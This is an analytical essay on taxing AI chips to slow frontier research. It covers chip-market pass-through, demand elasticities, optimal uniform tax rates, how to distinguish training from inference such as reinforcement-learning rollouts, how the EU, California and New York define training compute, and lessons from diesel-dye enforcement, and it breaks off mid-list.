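Futurum (2026) puts inference at 26.1% of spending in 2022 and expects it to reach 71.7% in 2030. But its forecast covers a market worth $149 billion in 2030, while Epoch AI expected global investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Futurum is therefore counting only a small part of AI computing, and may leave out most of developers' internal training. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* uses a broader measure and projects that inference will take more than half of AI computing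 by 2030. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) projects that inference will exceed 45 gigawatts in 2035, with training still above 35, partly because companies will keep adapting models to their own needs.

None of these forecasts separates frontier training from the training of small models or recommender systems. Inference could grow to 70% of the world's AI computing because banks, hospitals and shops use AI more, even if OpenAI and Anthropic still used half of their own computing for research. The share of the tax falling on frontier research would then depend on how much computing those two companies used compared with everyone else.

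AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research, projects that the leading company will devote only about 20% of its computing to outside customers in 2027. Research experiments would use 35%, generating training data 20%, final training runs about 20%, and running the AI systems that do the research 5 to 10%. These figures are projections from one scenario, but Anthropic's share for serving, less than a third, is closer to the forecast's 20% than to Futurum's 71.7%.

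If the five developers kept 38% of the world's computing and followed the AI 2027 split, about 31% of a levy on AI chips would fall on frontier research. With Futurum's split for 2030, the share would be about 11%.

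## Which use falls more when chips cost more

A company can pay a tax without changing what it does. A frontier developer that bears $88 million of levy on a ninety-day run, as in the earlier example, may still train the same model. A bank that rents a few chips by the hour never gets a tax bill, but it may drop an AI service because the rental price has gone up. So even if frontier research bears about a fifth of the levy, it could shrink a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much of the levy reaches the prices users pay and how much each use falls when those prices rise.

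### Whether chip prices would rise

Economists call the share of a tax that reaches the buyer's price pass-through. For a small tax in a competitive market, it depends on which side can adjust more easily:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers raise output when they receive 1% more per chip. If it is 4 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear 80% of the tax. If sellers can't change their output at all, buyers bear none of it. To sell the same number of chips, sellers have to keep the price including tax where it was, so the tax comes out of their margin and neither training nor inference changes.

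The chip market in late 2026 is close to the case of fixed output. An accelerator needs a processor, stacks of very fast memory, and packaging, the factory step that joins them. A shortage of any one limits output, and memory is now scarce. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that the shortage will last through 2028. In August Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year and said that supply was the limit, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. Estrada (2026), an investment writer, puts the growth customers wanted at 100%. By November Nvidia had raised its forecast to about 75%, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, so supply may have some room to expand.

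Nvidia could afford to absorb a levy. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%. At that margin, a $40,000 accelerator costs about $10,000 to make. If Nvidia absorbed all of a $10,000 levy, it would still receive $30,000, about three times the production cost. A 25% levy on all its data center sales that quarter would have taken about $26.9 billion and left an operating profit of $50.6 billion.

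Nvidia also has a reason to keep selling every chip it can, because it would lose a lot of money if the memory and factory capacity it has promised to buy sat idle. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter and then to $390 billion in the next, according to TrendForce and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Rising memory prices add to the cost of each chip much as a tax would, but Nvidia's margin forecast doesn't reveal how much of that cost it passes on to buyers. Financial News (2026) reports that Nvidia expected higher memory prices to reduce its gross margin from 75% in the summer to 71–72% in the winter. On a $40,000 chip, the margin would fall from 75% to 71.5% if costs rose by $1,400 and the price stayed the same, meaning that Nvidia absorbed the whole increase. It would fall by the same amount if costs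 and the price both rose by about $2,000, meaning that buyers paid the whole increase. Distinguishing between these cases requires Nvidia's actual prices.

### What happens when buyers are waiting

If customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply at its current price, Nvidia could add the levy to that price and still sell every chip. Some buyers would drop out, and others who had been waiting would replace them.

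Suppose developers want 20,000 chips for training and other buyers want 110,000 for inference, but only 100,000 exist. If the seller divides them in proportion to demand, training gets about 15,400. Suppose a tax then raises the price by 25%, and the demand elasticity is 0.3 for training and 1 for inference. Developers still want 18,700 chips, but the other buyers want only 88,000. Training now gets about 17,500 of the 100,000 chips, 14% more than before the tax, because the tax reduced inference demand proportionally more than training demand.

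This example depends on its invented elasticities and on how the seller rations chips. But regardless of how Nvidia sets its price, a levy can reduce the total number of chips in use only if it reduces output or raises the price enough to leave some chips unsold.

A long-lasting levy could slow the growth of chip supply. If Nvidia and its suppliers earned less from each chip, memory makers would have less reason to build new factories. Buyers would then pay more of the levy as supply grew more slowly. That could take years, though, because Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. A levy meant to cause a slowdown in 2027 would mostly raise tax revenue at first.

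Most users get their chips through cloud companies, which may also absorb part of the levy. The 30% rise in rental prices by May 2026 shows that scarcity can move rents well away from what owners paid for their chips. If Nvidia passed on 60% of a $10,000 levy and the cloud company passed on half of that, users would bear $3,000, or about 12 cents an hour instead of 41 cents for the full levy.

### How users of AI models respond

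The best measurements of demand come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to many AI models through one connection. Mert Demirer and three other economists used its data in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Better models cost more and attract more users, so simply comparing prices and use across models would be misleading. The economists therefore looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because several companies sell access to the same model at different prices.

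The economists recorded each company's daily token sales for each model, for a total of 32,539 observations. They estimated how a company's sales changed when its price moved relative to other companies' prices for the same model, controlling for speed, delay and how much text the model could take in. A 1% higher price went with 1.11% fewer tokens sold, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.5%. When they ignored differences between models, the estimated drop was only 0.55%.

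An elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for a chip levy. It mostly measures customers moving to a cheaper seller of the same model, and a levy would raise every seller's costs. OpenRouter's software also picks sellers partly by price, so customers don't make all of these switches themselves. The economists think demand for AI as a whole is much less sensitive to price in the short run. The earlier estimate of lost consumer surplus, which assumed an elasticity of 1, may therefore overstate how much inference users would give up at first.

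Other work found similar results. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi ran separate regressions on OpenRouter data and got an elasticity of almost exactly one. Price explained only 18% of the variation in a model's token sales. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can sell, accounted for 80% of token use on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much as open ones on average. Many customers evidently care about something other than price. But OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and its users may be unusually willing to shop around.

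The response could be larger over several years, because companies need time to decide what to use AI for and to build or abandon products that depend on it. The 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reports that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about a thousandfold. Use has grown enormously over the same period, but models also became far more useful, so we can't estimate an elasticity from those two trends alone.

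An anecdote from Anthropic points the same way. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with finance chief Krishna Rao, the company cut the price of its Opus model when it released version 4.5, and use rose by far more than the price fell. Customers had been making do with a cheaper model. But they were also getting a new version of Opus, so the price cut can't account for the whole increase.

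By June 2026 some businesses were trying to spend less on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes a consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's models in a month, and quotes an executive who sees a growing risk that companies will switch to cheaper models. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) thought a recent fall in an index of AI spending might reflect such switching. A smaller model usually needs fewer chip-hours per answer, so chip use can fall even if customers ask just as many questions.

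### From the price of chips to the price of answers

These studies measure responses to the price of tokens, but a levy raises the price of chips. The difference matters most for frontier developers, because computing accounts for a small share of their prices. Anthropic's securities filing implied that serving its models cost less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue. If the cost of computing rose by 20% and Anthropic passed on the increase dollar for dollar, its prices would rise by less than 4%. With an elasticity of 1, its customers would also cut their use by less than 4%.

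A company that competes with twenty others to sell access to an open-weight model has much thinner margins. If it spent 90 cents of each dollar it charged on computing, the same tax would raise its prices by 18%. The tax would then reduce inference most among users of cheap open models, who pay frontier developers nothing, and least among customers whose payments help fund frontier training.

An elasticity of use with respect to chip prices of 1 is a reasonable guess for a bank that runs its own model, or for businesses in the long run. It could be 0.2 or lower for frontier developers serving their models.

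### How frontier developers respond

Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how training responds to chip prices. Nothing like OpenRouter exists for training runs, and only a handful of companies carry out the largest ones.

Developers kept buying when rental prices rose by 30% in 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, triple the amount in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic reportedly raised its quarterly spending from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters. Its deal for xAI's data center in Memphis costs more per year than the company spent on all its computing in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

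The spending by OpenAI and Anthropic does not show that they ignore price. Epoch AI names the two companies as the most likely causes of the shortage, so their demand pushed the price up, and they might have bought even more at the old price. Economists would need a price rise caused by something other than demand, such as a factory fire or a new tax, to measure an elasticity. The spending also covers both serving and training.

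Rao's interview is the most direct evidence of a developer's priorities. Anthropic has a minimum amount of computing for model development, and Rao said the company "will not go below" it even if this makes customers harder to serve. Anthropic's software can move chips between research, internal use and customers, so the minimum reflects a choice about which use to cut first. Rao also said the company could earn billions of dollars more by selling the computing its own employees use.

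Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 units of computing for research and won't let research fall below 55, and a levy means it can afford only 83 units in total. If it cuts research to the minimum, research falls by 8% and serving by 30%. If the minimum were 40, the developer might cut both by 17%. Rao didn't disclose the actual minimum, so its existence shows that research has priority when computing is short, but not how much research would fall. A finance chief who is raising money also has a reason to sound committed to the next model.

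Large companies could protect research by spending more instead. In 2025, when President Trump proposed a 100% tariff on semiconductors, CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* predicted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft might absorb the cost for a while to keep their AI plans on schedule. It predicted that small laboratories would face server prices 50 to 75% higher and might drop out of frontier work. The forecast comes from an opponent of the tariff, but companies with cash to spare would plausibly change their plans least.

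The earlier examples assume that a developer has a fixed research budget, which implies an elasticity of 1. If chips cost 20% more, the same money buys 17% fewer. With an elasticity of 0.3, the developer would buy only 5% fewer chips, but would have to increase its research budget by about 14% to pay for them. Much of the disagreement over training is therefore about whether developers could and would increase their budgets that much.

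Developers competing with each other can still be sensitive to price. In a simple economic model, two companies compete for a prize worth $10 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined computing. Each does best by spending $2.5 billion on computing. If computing costs 20% more for both, each still spends $2.5 billion and buys 17% less, so the elasticity is again 1. Their chances of winning stay the same because both cut back equally. The result would be different if an AI model had to reach some fixed level of ability to be worth anything, since a developer might then pay whatever was needed to reach it.

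An elasticity of 0.3 for training is therefore a guess that fits developers' stated priorities. The true value could be close to zero while investors are eager, or above 1 if they lose patience.

### The best single rate

The earlier formula for a tax on two uses comes from *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973), which considers a congested facility, such as a road, where some users do more harm than others but everyone pays the same toll. The lecture notes *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012) explain that if a higher toll mostly drives away clean cars, it does less good, so the toll should be lower.

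The rule follows from asking what happens when the government raises the tax per chip-hour, t, by one cent. Users give up a little training and a little inference. Each hour they give up was worth just enough to them to justify paying for the chip and the tax. The chip's cost is saved, so society loses t of value for that hour. In return, it avoids the hour's external harm, which is H for training and h for inference. If a and b are the hours of training and inference that users give up per dollar of tax, the net gain from a slightly higher tax is proportional to:

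a × (H − t) + b × (h − t)

The government should keep raising the tax until this reaches zero, which gives the earlier formula:

t = (a × H + b × h) ÷ (a + b)

If a chip-hour costs the same for both uses, this average weights each use's harm by that use's share of the hours multiplied by its elasticity.

Suppose an hour of frontier training does $10 of harm and an hour of inference does none. Training takes up 10% of chip-hours and has an elasticity of 0.3, so its weight is 0.03. Inference takes up 90% and has an elasticity of 1, for a weight of 0.9:

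t = (0.03 × $10 + 0.9 × $0) ÷ 0.93 ≈ $0.32

The tax is only 3% of the harm from training, because 97% of the hours it removes are inference. If each hour of inference also gave outsiders $0.50 of benefit, h would be −$0.50 and the best tax would be about −$0.16, which is a subsidy. The best tax is negative whenever the benefit to outsiders is above $0.33 an hour.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

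| Training's share of chip-hours | Elasticity of training | Elasticity of inference | External benefit of an inference hour | Best tax per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1 | None | $0.32 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.16 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | None | $1.00 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.3 | None | $2.70 |
| 50% | Same as inference | Same as training | None | $5.00 |

All five rows assume the same $10 of harm. At $0.32 an hour, the best levy would be about $7,800 on a $40,000 chip, somewhat less than the 25% levy in the earlier examples. At $5 an hour, it would be more than $120,000. The row with an elasticity of 1 for training and 0.3 for inference could be realistic if developers have fixed budgets and serve customers at high margins, even though it may look counterintuitive.

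The rule assumes that the harm from an hour of use doesn't depend on the total hours used, and that a chip's price reflects what it costs society. Nvidia's margin may violate the second assumption. At $30,000 a chip, the margin already adds about $1.22 to each hour of use. If Nvidia gets that margin by holding back output, people already use fewer chips than they would if chips sold at cost, and the best additional tax could be zero. If the memory shortage explains the margin, a tax mainly transfers some of it to the government.

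### When one use affects the other

Diamond's simple average also requires the two demands to be independent, so the amount of inference people buy must not affect how much training developers do. For AI chips, inference purchases probably do affect training, in two opposite ways.

Inference brings in revenue for training, so less inference could mean less training. If developers do one hour less of training for every 100 hours of inference that users give up, the best tax in the first example rises from $0.32 to about $0.42. But inference also competes with training for scarce chips, so less inference could instead mean more training. If developers do one more hour of training for every 100 hours of inference that users give up, the best tax falls to about $0.23. If they do more than about 3.3 extra hours, it falls below zero.

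Diamond found the same problem on crowded roads. The toll should be lower than the simple average when the most harmful drivers care little about the toll but a lot about congestion, because they fill the space that other drivers leave. Struyven gives a two-driver example in which the best toll is zero, even though each driver harms the other. During a chip shortage, frontier developers may resemble the most harmful drivers, because they keep buying when prices rise and complain mainly that they can't get enough chips. The case for a uniform levy is therefore weakest while chips are scarce.

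In a chip shortage, a tax on training alone would reduce training more than a uniform tax on chips would. Even if the total number of chips were fixed, developers would bid less for chips to train with, and other buyers would get them. A uniform tax doesn't change which buyer will pay more, so it doesn't shift chips away from training when prices are free to adjust.

### What fuel and vehicle taxes show

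In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) measure how much governments lose when a tax can't match the harm precisely. They compare real policies with an ideal tax that charges each product for exactly the harm it does. Under certain conditions, the share of the ideal tax's benefit that a policy achieves equals R², the share of the variation in harm that the taxed characteristic explains.

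Cars are the closest parallel to chips. American fuel-economy rules, like a chip tax, depend on what someone buys and not on what they do with it afterward. The rules treat two models with the same rating alike, even if owners typically drive one much farther before scrapping it. Jacobsen and colleagues compared ratings with lifetime carbon emissions and got an R² of 0.29, so rules based on ratings alone achieve only about a quarter to a third of the possible benefit.

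Imprecision sometimes does little harm. Jacobsen and colleagues used an improvement in the US government's fuel-economy test to measure the harm done by the old, less accurate ratings. A policy based on the old ratings would still have achieved more than 95% of the benefit, because the errors were small compared with the real differences between cars. Ignoring where people plug in their refrigerators also does little harm, although some regions have dirtier power plants. But electricity prices that vary roughly with the time of day achieve only a modest part of the benefit of hourly prices.

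The method assumes that each product's harm is fixed and that close substitutes don't tend to have similar errors in their tax rates. The result for cars held up when the economists relaxed the assumptions about demand.

Diamond's formula gives a similar comparison for a chip levy. If inference is harmless and each use falls in a straight line as its price rises, the best uniform levy achieves a ÷ (a + b) of the benefit of an ideal tax on training. That share is half when the weights are equal and a quarter in the earlier example with $2 of harm. In the example with $10 of harm and a $0.32 levy, it is about 3%, far worse than the fuel-economy rules. However, a $10 tax is several times the chip's hourly cost, so a straight line may describe developers' response poorly. If the elasticities stayed constant instead, the uniform levy would achieve about 10%.

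The comparison with cars also makes the levy look better targeted than it is. Every gasoline car does some harm, and a gasoline tax automatically charges people more when they drive more. Metering the hours each chip runs would make heavy users pay more, but it would still tax an hour of training the same as an hour of inference.

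## Where training ends and inference begins

A law that taxed training but not inference would have to define both before anyone could check how a company used its chips. The obvious definition is that training changes a model's parameters and inference does not. That is clear enough for pretraining or a bank's chatbot, but reinforcement learning combines training and inference in every step.

### One step of reinforcement learning

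Suppose a developer is training a model to get better at programming. In one training step, the model makes 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each of 512 problems, for a total of 8,192. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 as typical for a model with 32 billion parameters. According to *SortedRL* (2026), a leading model of that size takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate the rollouts for a step. The model's parameters don't change during that time.

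A program then tests each attempt and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Say 4 of the 16 attempts at one problem pass. A common method subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 0.43. The passing attempts get about +1.7 and the failing ones about −0.6. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the passing ones more likely. The software then copies the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

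Only the adjustment of the parameters is training if the law goes by the type of computation, because generating rollouts uses the same kind of software and involves the same work as answering customers' questions. If the law goes by purpose, the rollouts are training too, since the developer generates them only to improve the model. Some rollouts don't change the model, however. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero after the comparison. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that such a group contributes nothing to training, although it uses as much computing as any other. A law that counted only rollouts that changed the parameters would exclude that computing.

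### How much of the work is rollouts

Gholipour and colleagues timed the first 60 steps of a training run. Rollouts took 49% of the time in an average step, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. Earlier measurements they cite range from about 70% to more than 90%. For a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training methods, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least half. *SortedRL* gives 70% when rollouts can run to 16,000 tokens, and *APRIL* (2025) cites over 90%. All of these figures come from researchers interested in making rollouts more efficient, who may have picked settings where rollouts take up much of the time, and frontier developers' figures could differ. But half seems a reasonable lower estimate, and training agents on long tasks would raise the share.

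Rollouts take longer than their share of the operations would suggest. If the developer generates each token once and trains on it once, the earlier rule of thumb gives two operations per parameter for generation and six for training, so rollouts account for only a quarter of the operations. They take longer because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each new token, whereas during the update it can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. Chips that finish early may also sit idle until the longest rollout is done.

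A tax law has to define training and specify whether to measure it by chip time or by operations. Suppose a developer uses 10 million chip-hours for reinforcement learning and bears $4.1 million of the levy on them. If rollouts take 70% of that time and the law treats them as inference, a refund based on chip time returns about $2.9 million, while one based on operations returns about $1 million.

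How much the classification of rollouts matters to the whole tax depends on the size of reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, which frontier developers rarely publish. If rollouts take 70% of the chip time in reinforcement learning, their share of all chip time used to train the model is about 6% when reinforcement learning is a tenth the size of pretraining, 35% when the two stages are equal, and just over half when reinforcement learning is three times as large. In that last case, a law that classified rollouts as inference would exempt most of the work of training a frontier model.

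### Other mixed cases

Several other activities fall on different sides of the line depending on the test:

| Activity | Computation | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic data | Inference | Training | Changes a later model if the developer uses the data |
| Distillation | Inference by a large model, training of a small one | Training | A small model with some of the large one's abilities |
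| Evaluation | Inference | Testing | Information |
| Small experiments | Mostly training | Research | Lessons, and models that nobody uses |
| Customer fine-tuning | Training | The customer's own work | An adapted copy of a model |
| Conversations later used for training | Inference | Serving | May change a later model |

Synthetic data is training material written by a model. It is often used in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large model's answers to, say, a million questions. If the two models belong to different companies, the large model's owner sees only a customer submitting many questions.

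Rollouts can serve as synthetic data too. Developers usually discard them after each update, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the rollouts from a whole training run as a record, in addition to the parameters, of what the model learned. A developer that keeps them could use them months later to train a different model. If the tax depended on how each output was eventually used, tax authorities would have to keep reopening old bills.

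Evaluation normally does not change a model's parameters, but it can still improve the model that a developer releases. If the developer tests 20 versions and releases the best, those tests contributed to its ability. The same tests might also show that the model helps people make weapons.

When a bank fine-tunes a model on its own documents to answer questions about mortgages, that computation is training, but few people who worry about frontier AI would want to tax it.

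Answering a customer's question counts as inference, even if the developer later trains on the conversation. The customer would have asked the question anyway, so the later training didn't cause any of the chip use involved in answering it. A tax on training therefore only needs to cover the chip use for the training itself. This argument fails if the developer offers a free service mainly to collect training data.

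### How existing laws count

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act uses cumulative training compute to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute to count. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Developers should generally count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the computing used to generate non-public synthetic data, even data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Rollouts should count for the same reason, including those from which the model learned nothing. When a developer combines the parameters of several models, the training of each one counts. This addresses the earlier concern that companies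 could avoid a training tax by building a large model out of small ones.

The Commission leaves out evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behavior from a model. It also leaves out the original training of a large model that a developer distills into a smaller one, and experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans". That phrase will become harder to apply as AI agents do more of the research. If an agent both runs an experiment and changes the training program in response, it is unclear whether any human has learned from it.

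Customer conversations are also hard to classify under these rules. A model's replies to customers are synthetic text that the public can't see. If the developer later trained on them, a literal reading of the synthetic data rule could count the compute used to serve those customers as training. But the AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", which doesn't describe ordinary serving.

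The Commission treats anything the original developer does after starting the main pretraining run as part of the same model, so releasing an update doesn't restart the count. Another company takes on a developer's legal duties only if its changes use more than about a third as much computing as the original training. A bank modifying a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> of its own. The Commission says few modifications are currently that large.

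California's rule is much shorter. SB 53, included in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for frontier models. The count covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Rollouts presumably count as part of reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or evaluation.

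The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording, though it isn't in force yet. An earlier version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Lawmakers removed that clause in March 2026, along with a requirement that computing costs exceed $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

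The states don't specify whether computation used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold, and that could decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to generate private synthetic training data. The total is 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>, just above the threshold, but if the synthetic data doesn't count, it falls to 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the model isn't a frontier model under either law.

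### What a tax would need

These laws use training compute to decide which companies have to publish safety plans or report accidents. A rough count is good enough for a model far above or below the threshold, but under a tax every chip-hour changes the bill. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error that large could change the $88 million bill in the earlier example by up to about $26 million.

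Chip-hours would be a better unit for a tax than operations. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at one common precision and 1,979 trillion at a lower one. A tax per operation could charge twice as much for an hour on the same chip at the lower precision. It would also charge little for rollouts, because chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

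Lawmakers could also tax the market value of the computing. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, included a $100 million cost test based on the average price of renting computing when training began, according to a California Assembly analysis. Using market prices would stop a company from reducing its tax by charging itself an artificially low price for its own chips. But rental prices can rise 30% in a few months, as they did in 2026, and the tax would rise with them. A fixed cost threshold would also go out of date, since training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

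An example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose a developer has 100,000 of the $40,000 chips and divides them as follows:

| Use | Chips |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50,000 |
| Small experiments | 21,000 |
| Pretraining the next model | 8,000 |
| AI agents doing research and programming | 8,000 |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | 4,000 |
| Writing private training data | 4,000 |
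| Evaluation | 3,000 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 2,000 |

The numbers are invented, but half of the chips do research, in line with the earlier estimates for large developers. The 25% levy comes to $2,500 per chip per year over four years. If every experiment consists entirely of training and the government refunds the tax on everything it doesn't count as training, the developer pays:

| What the law taxes | Chips taxed | Tax per year |
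|---|---|---|
| Computation that changes parameters | 31,000 | $78 million |
| Training as California and New York count it, without synthetic data | 14,000 | $35 million |
| Training as the European Commission counts it | 18,000 | $45 million |
| Everything except serving | 50,000 | $125 million |

The definition based on computation raises more revenue than the legal definitions because it includes small experiments. But it would also tax the bank's mortgage model, and it gives developers a reason to replace taxed computation with untaxed rollouts and synthetic data.

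For a tax on finished frontier models, the Commission's definition is the best starting point. It covers computing that contributed to the model, including rollouts and private synthetic data, whether or not a particular sample turned out to be useful. Its rule for changes made by other companies would also exempt most customer fine-tuning. But in the example it leaves out 32,000 of the 50,000 research chips, mainly those used for experiments and agents, which is a serious gap if the goal is to slow the research that leads to better models.

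### Taxing everything except serving

Lawmakers could avoid most of these distinctions by taxing frontier developers on all their computing except what they use to serve outside customers. Rollouts, synthetic data, failed training runs and research agents would all be taxed, so officials wouldn't have to sort them. Hospitals and banks would owe nothing for training small models or running large ones. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve a minimum share of computing for outside customers would need a similar definition of serving.

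This rule simplifies some cases that complicate estimates of developers' computing. For example, Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and notes that it is debatable whether to count such chips as the developer's. The tax on those chips falls on inference whoever controls them, because they serve customers.

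It is harder to decide what the tax should cover at large companies with many businesses. Epoch AI has no definition of frontier AI that separates it from, say, video generation, and can't tell how much of Google DeepMind's work supports Google's other products. If the tax covered all of Meta, it would apply to training the system that chooses advertisements, which has little to do with frontier risk. If it covered only Meta's AI lab, the company could move experiments to another division. To prevent that, the law would at least have to include work that other divisions and contractors do for the lab.

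The exemption for serving also gives developers a reason to train on customers' sessions. A programming agent might spend an hour on a customer's software and run the customer's tests at the end. The developer can use the session much like a rollout, with the test results as the score, but the hour counts as serving. An internal rollout of the same length costs $0.41 more. Customer sessions probably wouldn't replace internal rollouts, because customers choose the tasks and may refuse to let the developer train on their work, but they would weaken the tax somewhat.

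A more serious objection is that the tax would also fall on research that makes AI safer. Developers use computing to check whether a model can help build a weapon, test whether it deceives its users, and study how it works inside, all without serving users. In the example, the developer would pay $7.5 million a year in tax on its 3,000 evaluation chips. It would also pay the tax on any chips it used for basic science.

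If safety research were exempt, the government would again have trouble defining what qualifies. A test of whether a model can break into computers measures how dangerous the model is, but also how well it programs. Some safety research involves training models too. The government could instead leave the first 10% of each developer's non-serving computing untaxed, whatever its purpose. That would save the developer in the example $12.5 million a year. However, an additional evaluation would still incur its full share of the tax unless it replaced other research, because the percentage is fixed regardless of how the developer uses its chips. A grant or legal requirement for safety testing would protect that work more directly.

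New York's registration list is the best guide to who might pay the tax. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027. These companies have trained, or started training, a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and they meet the law's $500 million revenue test. A tax should probably drop the revenue test, because it would exempt a startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, even if the startup used all its chips for frontier research.

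The threshold still depends on a definition of training, but officials would apply it once per company rather than to every chip-hour. A developer that has used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations is over the threshold under all the definitions above. As with the tax on large runs, a company near the threshold would have a reason to stay below it, because crossing it with 10,000 research chips would cost $25 million a year.

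Distillation is the largest gap. A company could buy millions of answers from a frontier model, use them to train a strong model of its own with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and owe no tax. The seller would owe no tax on those answers either, because it was serving a customer. Restoring the clause that New York removed would cover the buyer. But that clause applied to any model distilled from a frontier model, so without a minimum size it would also cover a hospital that distilled a small model to summarize patient notes.

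## Whether relief for inference could be policed

Any relief for inference gives developers a reason to report training as inference. At $10,000 a chip, a 25% levy on 100,000 accelerators comes to $250 million, so false paperwork could save a developer up to that amount. Governments have had the same problem with other goods that they tax for one use but not another, and economists have studied it closely for diesel fuel.

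### Red dye in diesel

The United States taxes diesel that trucks burn on public roads but not diesel for heating or farming. Trucks run just as well on heating oil, so a dishonest trucking company could once fill up with it untaxed, and an inspector who sampled the tank would have had trouble telling the difference. In October 1993, the federal government began requiring distributors to add red dye to untaxed diesel, which made red fuel in a truck on the highway evidence of evasion.

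*Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2008) compared fuel sales before and after the change. Diesel sales rose 26%, while sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. A boom in trucking might explain the rise in diesel sales but not the fall in heating oil sales. If the whole increase came from former evaders, about a fifth of road diesel had been escaping the tax.

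Other patterns in the data suggest evasion. The jump in diesel sales was larger in states with higher tax rates, where evaders had been saving more, and in states where audits probably cost more. Before the dye, heating oil sales depended less on the weather than they did afterward, as one would expect if many buyers were using the oil to fuel trucks. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that raising the tax rate by 10% before the dye would have raised revenue by only 6%, compared with 8.5% without evasion.

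The dye didn't end evasion. In an earlier version of the study, Marion and Muehlegger found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which distributors didn't have to dye, rose after the rule took effect.

Dyeing tax-exempt diesel works well because the distributor adds the dye once and it stays in the fuel, so an inspector can check a truck without reading the company's accounts. One marking is enough because each gallon is burned only once. A chip runs for about 24,500 hours and can switch between training and inference on the same day, and an hour of training leaves no lasting mark on it. Officials would have to rely on the type of chip, the operator's records, or measurements they take while the chip is running.

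### The American chip tariff of 2026

The United States already gives tax relief for some uses of AI chips. President Trump's proclamation of January 14, 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted most uses an American company might have for them.

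The tariff covers few chips. US Customs and Border Protection's filing guidance, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, sets two narrow bands of memory speed and processing performance. Nvidia's H200 falls inside one. Gastelum (2026) points out in *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* that the tariff doesn't apply to chips above both bands. Nvidia's GB200 is well above both.

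For chips inside the bands, CBP lists seven exempt uses:

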